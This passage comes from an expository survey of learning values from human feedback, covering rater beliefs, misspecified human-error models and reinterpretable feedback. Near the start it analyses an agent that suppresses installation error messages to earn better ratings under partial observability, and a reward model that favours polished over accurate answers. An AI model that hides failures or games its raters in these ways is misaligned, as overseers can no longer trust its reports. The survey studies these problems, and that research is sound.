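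In one of the paper's examples, an agent has installed some drivers and can now try to install a program called CUDA. It can run the installation normally or suppress the error messages. The rater sees only a log. If the installation succeeds, the log shows it either way. A visible failure scores 5 points lower than stopping after the drivers. A hidden failure scores a further r points lower, because nobody can fix it straight away.

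A hidden failure produces the same log as stopping after the drivers. If a rater who sees that log assigns probability p to a hidden failure, they value the log at −p(5 + r), compared with −5 for a visible failure. Suppressing the messages therefore earns better ratings whenever p is below 5/(5 + r). If r is 5, that is whenever the rater thinks a hidden failure is less than 50% likely.

A more suspicious rater does not always help. Suppose the installation is so likely to fail that the agent should stop after the drivers. A very suspicious rater will mark down the resulting log because the agent might have hidden a failure. The agent then learns to attempt the installation with all messages visible, even though the rater would have preferred it to stop.

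Lang and colleagues prove that if the system that maximizes the learned reward is worse than the best possible one, it shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, at least when each sequence of events always produces the same observations. In their terms, deceptive inflation means that raters overestimate the system more than they overestimate the best one. Overjustification means that they underestimate it less than the best one, but it delivers less real value. Neither definition requires the system to intend to deceive anyone.

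Now suppose the learner knows what the rater saw and what the rater would believe on seeing it. The comparisons reveal V(o) up to a constant, and the learner can try to work backward to G(s). This works only if no change to the rewards would alter G while leaving every V the same. In the paper's notation, B is the matrix of the rater's beliefs and Γ is the matrix that adds up the rewards of individual states into the value of a sequence. The remaining ambiguity is

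ker B ∩ im Γ

which is the set of changes to G that could come from rewards for individual states and that make no difference to the rater's judgments.

Another of the paper's examples has no such ambiguity. An agent installs Python and may then install the NumPy package, but the log records the second installation only if it fails. The log therefore looks the same whether the agent installed NumPy successfully or stopped after Python. The learner can work out the value of stopping early from other logs that contain the same states. It can then subtract that value, weighted by the rater's beliefs, from the rater's judgment of the unclear log to find the value of a successful NumPy installation.

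The CUDA example stays ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the learner can infer only the average value of the two cases from the ratings. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent suppressed the messages, the learner could raise the value of success with suppression by 4, lower the value of ordinary success by 1, and still predict the same ratings. It might then conclude that suppressing messages is good in itself.

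### Modeling what the rater believes

A rater watching a coding agent does not assign a probability to every sequence of events that could have happened on the computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use a more realistic model in which the rater thinks in terms of features, such as whether the code works or contains a security flaw. Each feature i has a weight wᵢ that represents how much the rater likes it. The real value of an outcome x and the rater's feedback on an observation o are

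G(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) × wᵢ

feedback(o) = Σ bᵢ(o) × wᵢ

where fᵢ is how strongly the feature is really present and bᵢ is how strongly the rater believes it is present. The weights are the same in both lines. If the learner knows f and b, it can use the feedback to find the weights, then use the weights to value what really happened. The main analysis assumes that raters can report these totals as numbers.

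Suppose a rater gives code 2 points for working and takes off 10 for a security flaw. The rater misses a flaw in a working program and gives it 2 points. A learner that assumes the rater saw the flaw will conclude that flaws don't matter. If the learner knows the rater missed the flaw, it will instead attribute the 2 points to the working code and learn nothing about flaws, because any weight for them, even a positive one, fits the feedback.

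The learner can resolve this with a second program whose flaw the rater does notice. The rater gives it −8, so the learner can infer a weight of −10 for the flaw and apply it to the first program too, which is really worth −8, not 2. Without a model of the rater's beliefs, the learner would see two programs with the same features but different scores, 2 and −8, and would probably treat the difference as random error.

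Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity vanishes if the real features of every possible outcome can be written as a weighted sum of the features the rater believed were present in the examples. The rater can miss many flaws but must notice some, and the same goes for anything else that affects an outcome's value. Prior knowledge can make up for some missing feedback. In another of their examples, a learner needs a child's ratings of four stories to find the weights of four features, but only three if it already knows that the child's weights for scariness and moral lessons are equal and opposite.

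Nobody has a list of the features a rater uses, let alone a table of what the rater believes about each one. The paper therefore introduces covering belief models. A belief model covers the true one if, for every set of values the true model allows, it can reproduce both the real value of every outcome and the rater's feedback on every observation.

For example, a rater may judge code by its readability, while the learner's model contains only line length and number of comments. Suppose readability is a weighted sum of these two features, and the rater's impression of readability is the same weighted sum of their impressions of the two. The learner's model then covers the true one, because it can represent both the true values and the rater's feedback without including readability. If a covering model leaves no ambiguity, any weights in it that fit all the feedback give the right value for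 every outcome. But a covering model is always at least as ambiguous as the true one, so adding features to be safe may leave the learner unable to choose between explanations of the feedback.

Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from a capable AI model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. One copy of the model would represent what really happened, and another what the rater thinks happened. For the second copy, developers might prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version. They would fit the weights to the rater's feedback using the second copy's activations, then apply those weights to the first copy's.

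The paper describes imitating the rater's beliefs as the most speculative part of its proposal. A prompt can make a model answer as a person would, but the model's activations may still encode facts that the person doesn't know. The paper is entirely theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

### Do raters' beliefs change their feedback?

Two experiments changed what raters believed while keeping the task the same. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) report the larger one in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*. They asked 211 people to help a cartoon elf plan a route to a cookie across a grid with holes in it. They randomly assigned participants to read either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery near the edges. The goal was always to reach the cookie without falling. Participants never saw the elf move, so they could not check what they had read.

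Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route beside the holes. They then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that interrupted the elf and forced a new plan. The researchers measured how closely the routes matched the best ones for slippery and for stable ground.

Half of the design used pictures of grass and half pictures of ice. With grass, the warning about slippery ground raised the perceived risk of slipping by 1.33 standard deviations compared with the reassuring text, and each additional standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with feedback 0.45 standard deviations more cautious. With ice, the figures were 0.92 and 0.36. Multiplying the two steps and averaging over both pictures gives the warning's effect on the caution of feedback through perceived risk, which is 0.46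 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.65).

The text changed feedback by a further 0.48 standard deviations with grass and 0.66 with ice in ways that the measure of perceived risk did not capture. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, although the text described the ground without recommending a route. The researchers found no evidence that the effect differed between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections would probably not remove it.

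A learner designed to assume everyone knows the ground is stable would wrongly infer from the cautious feedback that people prefer long routes. The study did not train a learner, so it did not measure how large this error would be. It also used a simple game and blunt instructions, and most participants were undergraduates, so the effect of subtler misconceptions could be smaller.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) changed people's beliefs about an agent's abilities. Some participants watched a video of a simulated self-driving car obeying the law and overtaking safely. Others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Every participant then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious.

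Participants who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the chance that the person who saw the crash preferred caution more would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other person did. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

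This evidence is weaker than that from the elf study. The researchers recruited 259 people but analyzed only 46 in each group, mainly because many failed attention checks. They also used only answers given with extreme confidence. The videos could have affected which answers people were that confident in, so the groups may no longer have been fully comparable.

Preferring cautious driving can be reasonable, because a fast route along a cliff is a good choice only for a car that can drive it safely. Dandekar and colleagues explored this in a simulation where an agent took random actions some of the time and an artificial rater assumed a rate for those actions. The agent usually did best when the assumed rate was correct. When the agent acted at random half the time, its average score was −7.4 if the rater assumed the correct rate and −8.5 if it assumed the agent never acted at random. When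 the agent never acted at random, assuming a 10% rate cut the score from 7.9 to 3.5.

The paper recommends telling raters about an agent's known limitations and showing them its latest behavior between rounds of feedback. This could correct some shared misconceptions before they affect the labels, but developers would first have to know which misconceptions their raters have.

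## How accurate must the model of human error be?

In the tax-law example, the assistant knew how often its user made mistakes but not where, and it became almost certain of something false. No error model will describe a person exactly, so it matters a lot whether a learner with a nearly correct model will infer nearly correct values.

Most research on this question is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers a person's reward function from the person's actions rather than from approvals or comparisons. The main results date from 2017 to 2024, and some seem to contradict each other.

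### Good predictions, wrong values

A learner can check its predictions against a person's behavior, but it can't observe the person's values. In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 blog post, Steinhardt and Evans argue that a learner can therefore predict well and still get the values wrong. In their example, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day correctly, but if small flaws make it wrong on two days, it scores 98% and the learner prefers the first model. By Berk's result, more data would only strengthen the preference for whichever model predicts better.

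Even a close look at someone's behavior may not lead the learner to the right hypothesis. Someone working toward a goal behaves differently in detail from someone who enjoys the work, so Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to expect that detailed observation would favor the right hypothesis, but they don't find this reassuring. They point out that linguists expected language models built on grammatical trees to predict text better than models that treat it as a plain sequence of words, but the plain models predicted it better.

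They also simulated a learner that watches Alice put off a tedious task until the last of the nine days she has to finish it. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 unit, and the learner has to infer how much she values finishing. One version of the learner assumes that she plans perfectly apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it is very confident that finishing is worth less than 1 unit to her. When she does the work on day nine, its estimate returns to roughly where it began, because it now attributes all nine choices to heavy noise. Another version allows for the possibility that Alice gives extra weight to whatever is immediate, as procrastinators do, and it never becomes confident that finishing is worth so little to her.

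*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar point about reward models. It treats the learned reward as a weighted sum of real quality and a spurious feature that raters happened to reward. Suppose the weights are equal and the spurious feature is polish. A careful answer with a quality of 0.8 and a polish of 0.3 scores 0.55, while a glib one with 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.70. If polish and quality usually went together in the training data, this reward would have predicted ratings well. But a system trained to maximize it will favor answers like the glib one, whose polish makes up for their lower quality. The paper gives an example in which such training lowers the share of answers that people find acceptable.

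### A tiny error in the worst place

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a mathematical link between error in the human model and error in the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual behavior and the model's predictions. Their learner keeps only a maximum-likelihood estimate instead of a posterior. This estimate consists of the reward parameters that make the observed behavior most probable under the learner's model.

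Their first theorem is negative, and it applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. Take any error model, any set of observed actions and any divergence above zero, however small. There is then a possible teacher who stays within that divergence of the model in every situation, for whom the observed actions were the most likely ones, and whose true reward is far from the learner's estimate. The paper puts the squared error at more than half the squared width of the parameter space. (That is slightly too strong. If the estimate falls in the middle of an interval, no point is that far away, and the most the argument can guarantee is a quarter.)

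Suppose a user sets the length of an assistant's answers with a slider that runs from 0 to 1. The assistant assumes that users choose position x with probability density 2(1 − x) if they want short answers and 2x if they want long ones. This user chooses 0.9, which favors "long" by 1.8/0.2, or 9 to 1. In fact the user wants short answers and behaves as the model predicts, except that one time in a thousand the slider sticks within a strip at 0.9 that is a millionth of the slider's length. The divergence between the user's behavior and the model is less than 0.01 nats. But because the strip is narrow, the density inside it is about 1,000, which makes 0.9 the user's most likely position. A learner that accounted for the sticking would favor "short" by more than 500 to 1.

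Hong and colleagues doubt that such cases matter in practice, as the slider example illustrates. The slider sticks only once in a thousand settings, so the assistant will rarely see the misleading evidence. To mislead the assistant over 20 settings, the slider would need a sticking point at each of the 20 positions observed and would have to stick every time. If it still stuck only once in a thousand settings overall, the chance of it sticking all 20 times would be one in 10⁶⁰.

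### When a small error stays small

Their second theorem gives conditions under which a small error in the model can cause only a limited error in the reward:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

θ* is the true reward parameters, and θ̃ is the learner's estimate of them. D is the divergence between the person and the model, averaged over the situations the person meets, and c measures how sharply the person's behavior distinguishes one reward from another.

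With unlimited data, the learner's estimate fits the behavior at least as well under its model as the true parameters do, but no better than a perfect description would. The true parameters fit worse than a perfect description by exactly the divergence D, so the estimate and the true parameters differ in fit by at most D. If the fit worsens by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the estimate, the squared distance between the estimate and the true parameters can't exceed 2D/c. Because this limits the squared error, halving the largest possible error requires reducing D to a quarter.

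The theorem requires that a single set of reward parameters fits the behavior best and that the behavior is strongly log-concave in those parameters. Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downward everywhere at a rate of at least c. Roughly speaking, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must never make vanilla more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks this rule. Going up is the best move when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, so seeing someone go up supports two separate ranges of reward.

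Ordinary comparisons satisfy the condition only if the gaps in value are limited. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of picking the better option. If gaps never exceed 1, c is about 0.2, and a divergence of 0.01 nats limits the typical error in the gap to 0.32. If gaps can reach 5, c is only 0.0066 and the limit rises to 1.7.

The lapse term from an earlier section violates the condition even for moderate gaps. Once a choice looks like a slip, a larger gap barely changes its probability, so the curve levels off instead of continuing to bend. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a learner that uses a lapse term to protect against misclicks.

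Hong and colleagues also derive limits on D for particular biases, such as short-sightedness, which they represent with a discount factor γ: a reward one step later counts for γ times as much. These limits can be very loose. With five actions, a top reward of 3, a true discount factor of 0.97 and an assumed one of 0.98, the limit on D is 500 nats. Experiments are a better guide to the likely size of the errors.

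### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

In the first experiments, a simulated person crossed an 8-by-4 grid to reach a goal worth 3 points. The learner had to infer the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. The grid also contained lava and a safer stopping place worth 1 point, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The simulated person either underestimated this risk or was too short-sighted, while the learner assumed noisy but unbiased choices. In all three grids, the error in the inferred reward grew with the divergence between the assumed and actual behavior, but less than proportionally.

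The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which a pilot steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 10,000 observations at a time. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines, and others were still learning to fly.

In a test with human data, 10 people played the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a distant pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and treated its behavior as the true human behavior. They then gave the learner error models that mixed a near-optimal pilot with this program in different proportions. The learner located the pad more accurately as the program's share of the mix increased.

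This is encouraging, but the mixtures moved directly toward the right answer, whereas real attempts to improve a model may fix one bias and miss another. The learner also inferred only one number in each experiment. When values have thousands of dimensions, a small error can matter in many more ways.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that a learner generally can't recover all the preferences of a teacher who is still learning if it assumes only "no regret", meaning that the teacher's average shortfall from the best behavior shrinks to zero. A teacher can meet that standard without ever revealing which of two bad options is worse. If the teacher follows the Boltzmann model, the paper bounds the error based on how often the teacher visits each situation. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational teacher would need to know the exact value of every action, which the paper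 notes is a demanding assumption for a teacher who is still learning.

### Which wrong models are harmless?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. They assume the learner has unlimited data, so it knows how often the person takes each action in each situation. The learner then chooses a reward that would produce this behavior if its model of the person were correct. The inferred reward passes their weaker test if it has the same best policies (complete rules for how to act) as the true reward, and their stricter test if it ranks all policies in the same order.

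A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model passes the weaker test whenever the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often. The person's choices don't have to follow the Boltzmann formula. The user from the tax-law example doesn't meet this condition, because they approve wrong answers more often than they reject them.

The stricter test is much harder to pass. Suppose a user chooses among three drafts worth 3, 2 and 0 points, and picks the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A Boltzmann learner will correctly infer which draft is best, but it will also conclude that the other two are equally good, so it may offer the worst one if the best is unavailable. The only error the Boltzmann model tolerates under the stricter test is a wrong β, which just rescales the rewards. Even a wrong β is harmless only with plenty of data,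 because a learner that overestimates β updates too much on each choice.

Skalse and Abate's results show that a learner that assumes people always act optimally fails both tests if that assumption is wrong in any way. This is another reason to prefer noisy models of human behavior.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a reward function gives 90 points for entering a room and takes away 100 points on leaving it one step later. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, these cancel out (90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0), so they don't affect the person's behavior, and the learner can't tell whether the person's reward function includes them. With a discount factor of 0.89, the same visit is worth 1 point. If both amounts are a thousand times larger, the visit is worth 1,000 points and may matter more than anything else. Wrong assumptions about the effects of actions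 cause a similar problem.

Both tests are all-or-nothing. In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that a slightly wrong discount factor would still lead to a reward with similar best policies. Their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that this is not guaranteed. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in reverse order. Even a tiny error in the discount factor makes it impossible to guarantee that the learned reward is within 0.5 of the true one.

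The paper also criticizes Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the squared distance between the true and inferred rewards. If the true reward for an action is 0.01 and the learner infers −0.01, the distance is tiny, although the learner has the preference backwards. The distance may be huge if the learner infers 100 times the true reward everywhere, even though it will still make the right choice every time. Skalse and Abate also object that more than one reward usually fits the data equally well, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether strong log-concavity is typical.

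Using their own measure, Skalse and Abate prove that no error model in which behavior changes continuously with reward can withstand even small errors in the predicted behavior. For example, with β = 1, someone who values A over B by 0.01 picks A 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. This seems less alarming than the result on discount factors, because a person who barely cares which option they get loses little if the learner chooses the wrong one. The measure doesn't depend on how strongly the person cares, so reversing even a weak preference produces the largest possible error.

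The loan example also helps reconcile the two groups' results. Adding a loan to the reward function doesn't change the teacher's behavior, so the fit stays flat in that direction, c is zero, and the limit of 2D/c is infinite. The positive theorem therefore applies only when every change in the reward parameters changes what the teacher does.

A learner could rule out large loans by considering only certain rewards, but the true reward would have to be among them. A prior that makes large loans improbable might do much the same less rigidly. Skalse and Abate's theorems concern what a learner can guarantee for every possible reward, so they don't show how often the learner would go badly wrong. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), combines these results with an analysis of which rewards remain indistinguishable even under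 a correct model.

### Knowing the type of mistake

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated teachers with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an illusion of control over random events. The learner computed a full posterior and was scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better.

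When the learner knew exactly how a teacher was irrational, it could learn more than from a perfectly rational teacher. One simulation had a car merging into traffic, with four possible rewards, and the learner knew how many steps ahead the driver planned.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
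| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The learner found out almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver, who merged between two other cars whatever the reward. Its estimates stayed close to the 25% it would have given each reward without seeing any driving. The short-sighted drivers also merged unless they cared a lot about speed. Those who did went off the road to overtake, which revealed their preference.

Chan and colleagues also used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 64 possible rewards. For seven of the eight irrationalities, there was at least one setting where the learner did better after 30 observed actions than it did with a rational teacher. Many other settings made learning harder, so irrational teachers are not better in general.

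Treating a biased teacher as Boltzmann-rational made the results much worse, and this effect was far larger than the differences between types of irrationality. The learner could even give the true reward a lower probability than it did before seeing any behavior. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. The learner assumes that the person weighed both rewards, so it concludes that the nearby one can't be much smaller.

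The learner didn't need a perfect model of human error. In many cases, it did much better than a learner that assumed Boltzmann noise, even when it knew only the type of irrationality and not its strength. It also did much better when it assumed a low discount factor for a person who actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead.

Each reward in Chan and colleagues' random problems consisted of only three numbers, which probably left little room for anything like the hidden loans. This may explain the apparent conflict with Skalse and Abate's proof that learners can't tolerate a slightly wrong discount factor. A learner with a more flexible reward function, such as a neural network, might tolerate less error.

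### Options the teacher never considered

A learner can also be wrong about what the teacher was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger pack in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If the robot knew the shopper had noticed only one pack, it would learn nothing about their taste in packaging from the purchase.

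Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated 20-by-20 grids. A simulated person demonstrated the best route they could think of, and a robot inferred how much they disliked lava and long journeys. The researchers varied both the routes the person considered and the routes the robot assumed the person had considered. They measured regret as the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. The table gives their results for three kinds of error, with 24 cases of each.

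| Robot's mistake about the options | Mean regret | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Some options wrong, but the person did consider the best one | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| Adds options, including the best one, that the person never considered | 0.228 | 1.6 |
| Adds such options and also leaves out some that the person did consider | 2.059 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so most of these mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret. In one, the person could think of only two bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of the person's options left out the other bad route but included several shorter ones with less lava. The chosen route was the worst on that list, so the robot inferred that the person liked both lava and long journeys, when in fact the person disliked both.

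These cases came from randomly chosen sets of routes, but a natural misunderstanding can also do harm. In another test, the person took "goal" to mean the place to finish, so they considered only routes that ended there. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Wrongly including this one route led to a regret of 0.67.

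Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err toward assuming that people had many options, because the worst results occur only when it leaves out an option the person considered. The robot would still misread the peanut purchase, but in the simulations that kind of mistake did about a ninth as much harm on average. They also suggest that the robot check its assumptions with the person when a choice looks implausible, and fall back on a safe default if the person does something its model ruled out.

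## Can the learner change its mind about what earlier feedback meant?

The robot that watched someone buy expensive peanuts concluded that the shopper likes flashy packaging. A month later, it might learn that the shopper never noticed the cheaper pack. Whether it can then undo its conclusion depends on what it has stored.

Suppose a user rates an assistant's drafts from 1 to 5. The assistant treats 5 as the best mark, but the user thinks 1 is the best. The user wants short answers, so they give two short drafts a 1 and two long drafts a 5. If the assistant assumes that each rating has a 10% chance of being flipped, each one multiplies the odds that the user wants long answers by 9. Starting from even odds, the assistant ends up 99.98% sure that the user wants long answers.

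A second assistant also considers whether the user has the rating scale backwards, and initially puts the chance at 2%. After the four ratings, the user remarks that one draft got a 1 because it was perfect, which shows that they do have it backwards.

| Combination | At the start | After four ratings | After the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants thorough answers, reads the scale normally | 49% | 98% | 0 |
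| Wants short answers, reads the scale normally | 49% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Wants short answers, has the scale backwards | 1% | 2% | 99.98% |
| Wants thorough answers, has the scale backwards | 1% | 0.0003% | 0.02% |

The remark contains no direct evidence about length, but it reverses the meaning of all four ratings. The first assistant can't make this correction because it stored only its belief about the user's values. It could invert its odds if it knew they came entirely from ratings, but a stored probability usually combines ratings with other evidence, such as choices between drafts, and doesn't show how much came from each. The assistant therefore needs four new ratings, correctly interpreted, to get back to even odds.

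The second assistant did not need the original ratings because it had considered this misreading from the start. But suppose the app displayed the scale upside down only on Tuesday, and none of the assistant's hypotheses allowed for this. Then the assistant cannot correct the error using its joint posterior alone. It has to go back to the dated ratings and redo the calculation with Tuesday's ratings reversed.

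A learner that can add explanations after seeing feedback can use them to explain away ratings that conflict with its current view. For any 20 such ratings, some explanation of which ones the user got backwards will make them all fit. If the learner had spread its prior evenly over the roughly one million possible explanations of this kind, each would have started at about one in a million, and the one that fits would do no better than the assumption that the user rated at random. A learner that invents the explanation after seeing the ratings and gives it a prior of 1% avoids this penalty. It should look for separate evidence that the user got those ratings backwards, such as an error log from the app.

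### Uncertain and reinterpretable feedback

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski distinguishes uncertain feedback, which the learner treats as possibly wrong, from reinterpretable feedback, whose meaning the learner can later revise. The first assistant had only uncertain feedback. Its flip rate let it treat any single rating as a mistake, but it could not question its interpretation of the rating scale.

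Demski describes two ways to give uncertain feedback. In a Jeffrey update, the teacher tells the learner what its final probability should be. With virtual evidence, the teacher specifies only how strongly the feedback should count. Suppose the teacher is fairly confident that an answer is good, and the learner is already 99% sure. A Jeffrey update to 90% would make the learner less sure, while virtual evidence that multiplies the odds by 9 would raise its belief to 99.9%. Demski prefers virtual evidence because the teacher doesn't have to work out the right final probability.

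Neither method lets the learner discover that a whole type of feedback means something else. For example, it couldn't discover that a teacher's feedback is worse just before lunch, or that "weird", which usually means unusual, sometimes means bad. Demski also wants a learner to keep what it learned from old labels when its concepts change, such as when it decides that the line between fruit and vegetables isn't useful.

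### Robots that reinterpret their teachers

Robotics researchers had already described how a learner could do much of this. Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014), in *A social learning formalism*, treat every learning algorithm as an "interpretation hypothesis", a guess about how a teacher's behavior relates to what the teacher wants. Their learner considers combinations of a utility function, which represents what the teacher wants, and a rule for how the teacher gives feedback. It updates the two together, as in the joint inference of values and reliability described earlier.

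The rule can describe much more than how accurate a teacher's feedback is. One teacher may praise good results, another may praise improvement, and a third may press the reward button to encourage a robot that keeps failing, as people do in experiments.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot throws a basketball, narrowly misses the hoop and hears "good robot". It might infer that the ball should land near the hoop. If it later works out that only baskets count, it can reinterpret the comment as praise for a throw that came closer than earlier ones. The robot can also test its interpretations by repeating an action. A teacher who rewards performance should respond the same way both times, while one who rewards improvement should be less impressed the second time.

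The evidence for a new interpretation often comes from another kind of feedback that the learner understands better. Cederborg and Oudeyer imagine a robot that learns an easy task from demonstrations. It then searches its history for the facial expressions and remarks that followed its mistakes on that task, and uses these cues to learn harder tasks.

The assistant with the misread scale could benefit in the same way. Suppose the user had also twice picked the shorter of two drafts, with the same 10% flip rate. Together with the four ratings, these picks would raise the probability that the user has the scale backwards from 2% to 62%, without any remark from the user. A third pick would raise it to 93%.

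Exact calculation soon becomes impractical when the teacher could be following many different rules. Cederborg and Oudeyer therefore suggest alternating between estimating the teacher's values and estimating the rule behind the feedback, as in the method for estimating annotators' reliability. They offer their algorithms as illustrations of the approach, not as finished systems.

A later survey by Cederborg (2017), *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, covers several working systems of this kind. One starts with the meanings of some of its teacher's phrases, such as "go left" or "good robot", and infers the rest while learning the task. Other systems do this with raw speech or EEG recordings of the teacher's brain activity.

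Another system learns from silence by estimating the teacher's training strategy. Suppose a teacher praises 80% of good moves and scolds 30% of bad ones. Silence then multiplies the odds that a move was bad by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. If the teacher instead praises 20% of good moves and scolds 80% of bad ones, silence multiplies the odds that the move was good by 4. A learner that assumed the first kind of teacher and discovers it has the second should reinterpret every earlier silence as evidence that the move was good.

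Cederborg stresses that no program can contain a fully accurate interpretation of a real person, although some interpretations are much better than others. This makes it hard to know what to revise when something seems wrong. If a teacher's orders look irrational, the learner has reason to defer to them more if its model of values leaves out something the teacher cares about, but less if it has misunderstood the orders. Cederborg suggests that the learner and the teacher could try to find the source of the misunderstanding together.

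### Learning how to learn

In the examples so far, designers chose which interpretations the learner could consider and how probable each one was initially. Demski agrees that a Bayesian learner doesn't need perfectly reliable feedback if it has the right prior, but doubts that anyone can supply that prior. Learning the prior from people would mostly solve this problem, but people don't fully endorse their own reactions.

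Developers can't write down everything people value, so they build a system that learns it. They then have to specify how it learns, including its error model, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that they can't detect a bad choice from behavior alone. They could have the system learn how to learn, but they would then have to specify another loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Each added level of learning helps, but it also gives developers something new to specify, which they can get wrong. Demski concludes that developers should not expect a perfect loss function at any level.

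The proposed way out is a single learner that learns at all levels and applies what it learns at one level to the others. A preference for simple explanations, for instance, is useful for inferring values and also for inferring how people make mistakes. Demski lists criteria for such a learner, which fall into three groups:

- **No perfect feedback:** any label may be wrong, teachers can express uncertainty, and the learner can reinterpret what they said.
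- **No perfect loss function:** the learner can improve at every level and share information between levels.
- **Process-level feedback:** people can criticize how the learner reached an answer as well as the answer itself. They can do this for every part of the system, and the learner generalizes from their criticism.

The last group is relevant to the tax-law example, where the hypothesis that the user wants answers to look right predicted the labels better than the true hypothesis did. In a comment on the agenda, Demski describes a similar model, which equates people's values with their feedback. This model is mistaken but predicts the feedback accurately, so more labels of the same kind won't rule it out. Process-level feedback would let people reject it directly.

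A standard Bayesian learner generalizes poorly from such a rejection. Suppose it gives 40% probability to "accurate", 40% to "looks right" and 20% to "sounds confident", and its developers delete "looks right". The remaining probabilities must add up to 100%, so "sounds confident" rises to 33%, although the developers would object to it for much the same reason. Demski considers adding a second level that learns which kinds of hypotheses people reject. But unless people can also criticize the second level, its mistakes will go uncorrected.

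Demski tried to meet the criteria with recursive quantilizers. A quantilizer chooses at random from the best-scoring few percent of a set of mostly safe options. This is a form of mild optimization, discussed in a later section. In the recursive version, quantilizers also choose the scoring rule, the set of mostly safe options and the percentage for other quantilizers, until another round would make no difference.

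By Demski's own assessment, this doesn't let the system reinterpret feedback. Someone has to decide how each piece of feedback changes the system, and Demski writes that "this update is fixed forever". The system may learn a better way to learn values, but this doesn't directly change how it responds to people's feedback about values.

The problem is hard to fix because each hypothesis would also have to include standards for judging hypotheses, including itself. In a comment on *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), Demski says the learner would then change the probabilities twice after an observation. It would first favor the hypotheses that predicted the observation, as usual. It would then use the standards in those hypotheses to raise or lower the probabilities of others. Demski says the second change seems to break Bayes' rule, and that it is "quite unclear" how all this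 should work.

Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, found none of its solutions to the regress satisfying. Learning what people mean by their feedback restates the problem, since the feedback used to learn this may also be wrong. A learner that judges itself stops the regress, but its conclusions depend heavily on its prior, and different such learners may disagree. The reviewers accept that a research agenda can pose problems without solving them.

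### Assuming that someone is trying to communicate

John Wentworth proposes a more specific starting point in *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020). The learner assumes the teacher chose a message to communicate something, and tries to infer why they chose it over the alternatives.

Suppose an assistant has three drafts: one short and plain, one short and technical, and one long and technical. The user wants one of them and can press only one of three buttons, labeled "short", "plain" and "long". Taken literally, "short" leaves two drafts equally likely. But a user who wanted the short, plain draft would have done better to press "plain", which fits no other draft. The assistant can therefore infer that a user who presses "short" wants the short, technical draft.

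If X is what the user wants and M is the message, the inference is

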